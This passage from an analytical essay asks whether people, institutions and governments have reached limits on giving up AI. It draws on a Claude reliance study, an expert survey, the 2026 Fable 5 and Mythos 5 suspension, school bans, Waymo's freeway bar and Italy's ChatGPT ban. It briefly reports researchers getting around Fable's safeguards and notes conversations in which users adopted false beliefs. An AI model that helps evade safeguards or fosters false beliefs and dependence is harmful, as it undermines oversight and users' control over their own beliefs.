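The study comes closest to identifying a limit in its reliance scale, which runs up to users who cannot function without AI. The researchers grouped 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance and estimated that in about a quarter of them the user's other sources of support had collapsed, because they were absent, estranged or rejected. Some users worried about running out of messages. But Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation, so they don't know whether users who ran out were unable to cope or found help elsewhere. A person who says "I can't get through my day without you" has described a goal and a risk, but has not shown that every other option failed.

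The study could also miss a real limit, because it does not count the loss of a skill as disempowering in itself. By that standard, officials who all used AI wisely but could not do their jobs without it would not be disempowered.

The researchers also rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had given a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within high-risk subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot fully explain the increase.

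They could not identify the cause, but one possibility they raise is that better models gave people fewer ordinary failures to complain about. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations and 50 of them, or 5 per cent, are worrying. If better models then remove 450 complaints about mistakes, the same 50 make up 9 per cent of the remaining 550, although nobody has become more dependent.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with potential for disempowerment. They gave lower ratings when they had acted on the advice and regretted it, but those who had adopted a false belief still gave higher ratings than average. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has lost control, at least over their beliefs.

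### What experts expect

*Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* reports a 2026 canvass of 386 experts by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina. Of these experts, 82 per cent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and in society's key systems within ten years, and 56 per cent thought that once AI is much more advanced, it will influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions.

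The respondents disagreed about how well people would cope. At that level of change, 45 per cent expected people to be only a little resilient or not resilient at all, while about half expected them to be somewhat to very resilient. About a third expected people to be mostly satisfied with AI, about a third expected them to be mostly dissatisfied, and about a third expected them to be equally both.

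These are expectations, and even a large number of them cannot establish that anyone has reached a limit. The phrase "influence, guide or control" is also broad. A weather forecast influences whether people take an umbrella, and nobody regards this as a loss of self-rule. An expert who pictured AI as a better weather forecast could have given the same answer as one who pictured it as a government.

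The essays that more than 200 of the experts wrote are more useful because they suggest what to look for. Many expect people to accept AI's influence passively and so feel no need for resilience. If they are right, complaints will be an unreliable warning sign, since people could complain less even as they lose control. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, instead expects people to rise to the challenge as they have before. The canvass cannot show who is right, but tests of what people can do without AI eventually might.

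### Nineteen days without two models

In June 2026 many people lost access to an AI system overnight. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. On the evening of 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off everyone within hours because it could not reliably tell its users' nationalities.

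According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government first enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique made a cyber weapon operable, while Anthropic said it exposed only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

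Customers lost only the newest models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company's other models would keep working. Willison (2026), a programmer who logged the cut-off on his blog, got an error message that pointed him to one of them, Opus 4.8. Rival companies' models also remained available.

The partners using Mythos had fewer good alternatives. Anthropic describes the model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Some American organisations regained access after the government approved it on 26 June. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published what flaws the partners would have found in those two weeks, so it is unclear whether losing access did any damage.

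The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable's new filter blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding, which then go to Opus 4.8. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

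For most customers this looks like a constraint. They had to work with an older model, and some will have lost time. But Fable had been out for only three days, which is too short for almost anyone to lose an old skill. The episode shows how people manage without the newest model, which is much easier than managing without AI.

The case shows no limit for a government that wants to be able to stop a model it considers dangerous, since one letter was enough to stop this one. But Rozenshtein notes that both sides wanted to settle quickly, and that the government did because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. The pressure to restore a model could be far greater after ten years of use if three days can create this much.

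### Schools in New York and Los Angeles

The two largest school districts in the United States announced restrictions on AI in the same week of September 2026. New York's restrictions last one school year and cover pupils up to eighth grade (about age 14). They affect nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the city's enrolment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Up to 50,000 high-school students can still use AI in supervised pilots, some for as little as 15 minutes a week. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for students of all ages.

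The districts can turn off a chatbot more easily than they can remove generative AI from the classroom. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, points out that presentation software, translation tools and programs that read text aloud now use it, and that Google summarises search results with it by default. Los Angeles told students not to interact with those summaries, but they can hardly avoid seeing them. Victor Lee, an education researcher at Stanford, told Klein that generative AI is "hard to disentangle" from everything else. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns for caution about AI in schools, called it lazy to argue that schools should therefore not try.

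Two school districts can disagree about whether they have reached a limit and both be right, if they have different goals. A district that wants to stop pupils from using chatbots to write essays in class faces constraints it can probably deal with. A district that wants no pupil to encounter anything written by AI may already be at a limit. Neither has shown that it tried every option, such as a different search engine or more work on paper.

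It is too early to know how pupils are coping. In New York, a panel of students, parents, teachers and experts will make recommendations in April 2027 on what to do next, according to *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. Even good exam results would be hard to interpret, because the city restricted screen time in the same year, pupils can still use AI at home, and many younger pupils had never relied on it.

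The exceptions to New York's moratorium may reveal more than the ban itself. Students with disabilities keep the assistive technology they need, and students who are still learning English keep other necessary tools. Losing these tools would probably harm these students most, but the moratorium won't test how they would manage without them. Teachers may also keep using AI to plan lessons, though not to grade work or make decisions about students, so the moratorium would not show whether they were losing the ability to plan a lesson unaided.

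### Driverless cars on Californian freeways

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, then paused freeway rides nationwide. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

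Passengers lost some of their faster routes, but this was at most a constraint because they could take a slower route, drive themselves or pay a human driver. How many chose each option is unknown. Withdrawing the cars may also make travel less safe, since Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

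The case shows no limit for the state, which wants to keep cars it considers unsafe off its freeways. The state had a regulator with the authority to act, a company that obeyed and millions of residents who can still drive. If most adults in a city someday had never learned to drive, the same order could leave people unable to get to work, even if the regulator had the same powers.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

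Researchers have measured in some detail the effects of ChatGPT's temporary withdrawal from Italy in 2023. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compares programmers in Italy with others in Europe, more than 8,000 in all, using their activity on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after they lost access to ChatGPT, then recovered. Meanwhile, more people in Italy turned to tools that get around internet blocks. Part of the recovery may therefore have come from people who got ChatGPT back, and that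 part isn't evidence of whether they could work without it.

Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 users and reaches a different result. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The two results are hard to reconcile, but neither is evidence of a limit. Most programmers seem to have dealt with the ban within days. ChatGPT was then only four months old, so almost all of them had learned to program without it.

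### Outages

AI outages come without warning, affect people who may have relied on a system for years, and happen often enough for researchers to compare many of them. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (2024), Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that investors traded fewer shares during ChatGPT outages. The drop was larger for companies that had just released news, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to make sense of the news.

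That is good evidence of use but weak evidence about ability. An investor who expects ChatGPT back within hours may sensibly wait instead of reading a company's accounts. An outage would show whether the investor could still read them only if it lasted until the investor was no longer willing to wait. The AI-free days in the Polish colonoscopy study come closer to testing ability, because the doctors had to carry on working and the researchers could count what the doctors found.

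Institutions could also arrange outages on purpose. Greg Sherwin, one of the experts in the Elon canvass, compares training for human resilience to "chaos engineering", in which Amazon's cloud business puts its systems under stress to find their weaknesses. An insurer could switch off its AI for a week in ten randomly chosen branches and count how many claims they settle correctly. If it did this every year, a slow decline would show up long before a real failure, and the insurer could test remedies, such as extra training, in half of the branches.

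### From one product to a whole society

Even a well-run drill tests only one institution at a time, while the others still have AI. Suppose 100 insurers in a country handle claims with AI, and 500 trained claims clerks are looking for work. If one insurer loses its system and needs 20 clerks, it can hire them within weeks. If all 100 lose their systems at once, they need 2,000 clerks, and at least 1,500 posts stay empty. A study of one insurer could therefore correctly find that going back to clerks is easy for that insurer, even though it would not be easy for all 100 at once.

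Users in these cases also had close substitutes or workarounds. Those who lost Fable could use Opus, and Italians who lost ChatGPT could still reach it by disguising their location. A society that gave up AI altogether would lose the substitutes too. It would also need authority over far more than one company. Ordering firms to switch off the models on their own servers would not be enough, because people around the world have already downloaded the parameters of other models, and a government cannot recall those copies.

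In some ways, though, a whole society might find it easier to give up AI than a single institution would. An insurer that gives up AI alone may lose customers to cheaper rivals, but that risk is smaller if all insurers give it up together. The imaginary research council with 8,000 applications and four assessors would have fewer applications to read if researchers could no longer write them with AI. How well one institution copes is therefore weak evidence of whether a whole society has reached its limit.

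Withdrawals of AI so far also tend to spare the people who would struggle most without it. New York exempted students who need AI to take part in lessons, some American organisations regained access to Mythos before everyone else, and Waymo kept running where it has most of its passengers. This is humane and sensible, but it makes AI look easier to give up than it may be.

In the table, "no limit shown" means that the actor met its goal, and "cannot tell" means that the evidence does not show whether it did. No case passes every step needed to show a soft or hard limit.

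| Case | Actor | Goal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy reliance on Claude, 2025 | Users who say they cannot cope without it | Running their own lives | Cannot tell |
| Fable 5 withdrawn, 2026 | Most customers | Getting their work done | Constraint |
| Mythos 5 withdrawn, 2026 | Partners defending computer systems | Finding flaws before attackers do | Cannot tell |
| Both models withdrawn, 2026 | US government | Being able to stop a model it considers dangerous | No limit shown |
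| School restrictions, 2026 | New York and Los Angeles districts | Keeping chatbots out of pupils' schoolwork in class | Constraint |
| School restrictions, 2026 | Pupils | Learning as well without AI | Cannot tell |
| Waymo freeway bar, 2026 | State of California | Keeping cars it considers unsafe off freeways | No limit shown |
| Waymo freeway bar, 2026 | Passengers | Getting where they want to go | Constraint |
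| ChatGPT blocked in Italy, 2023 | Programmers | Keeping up their output | Constraint |
| ChatGPT outages | Investors | Making sense of company news | Cannot tell |
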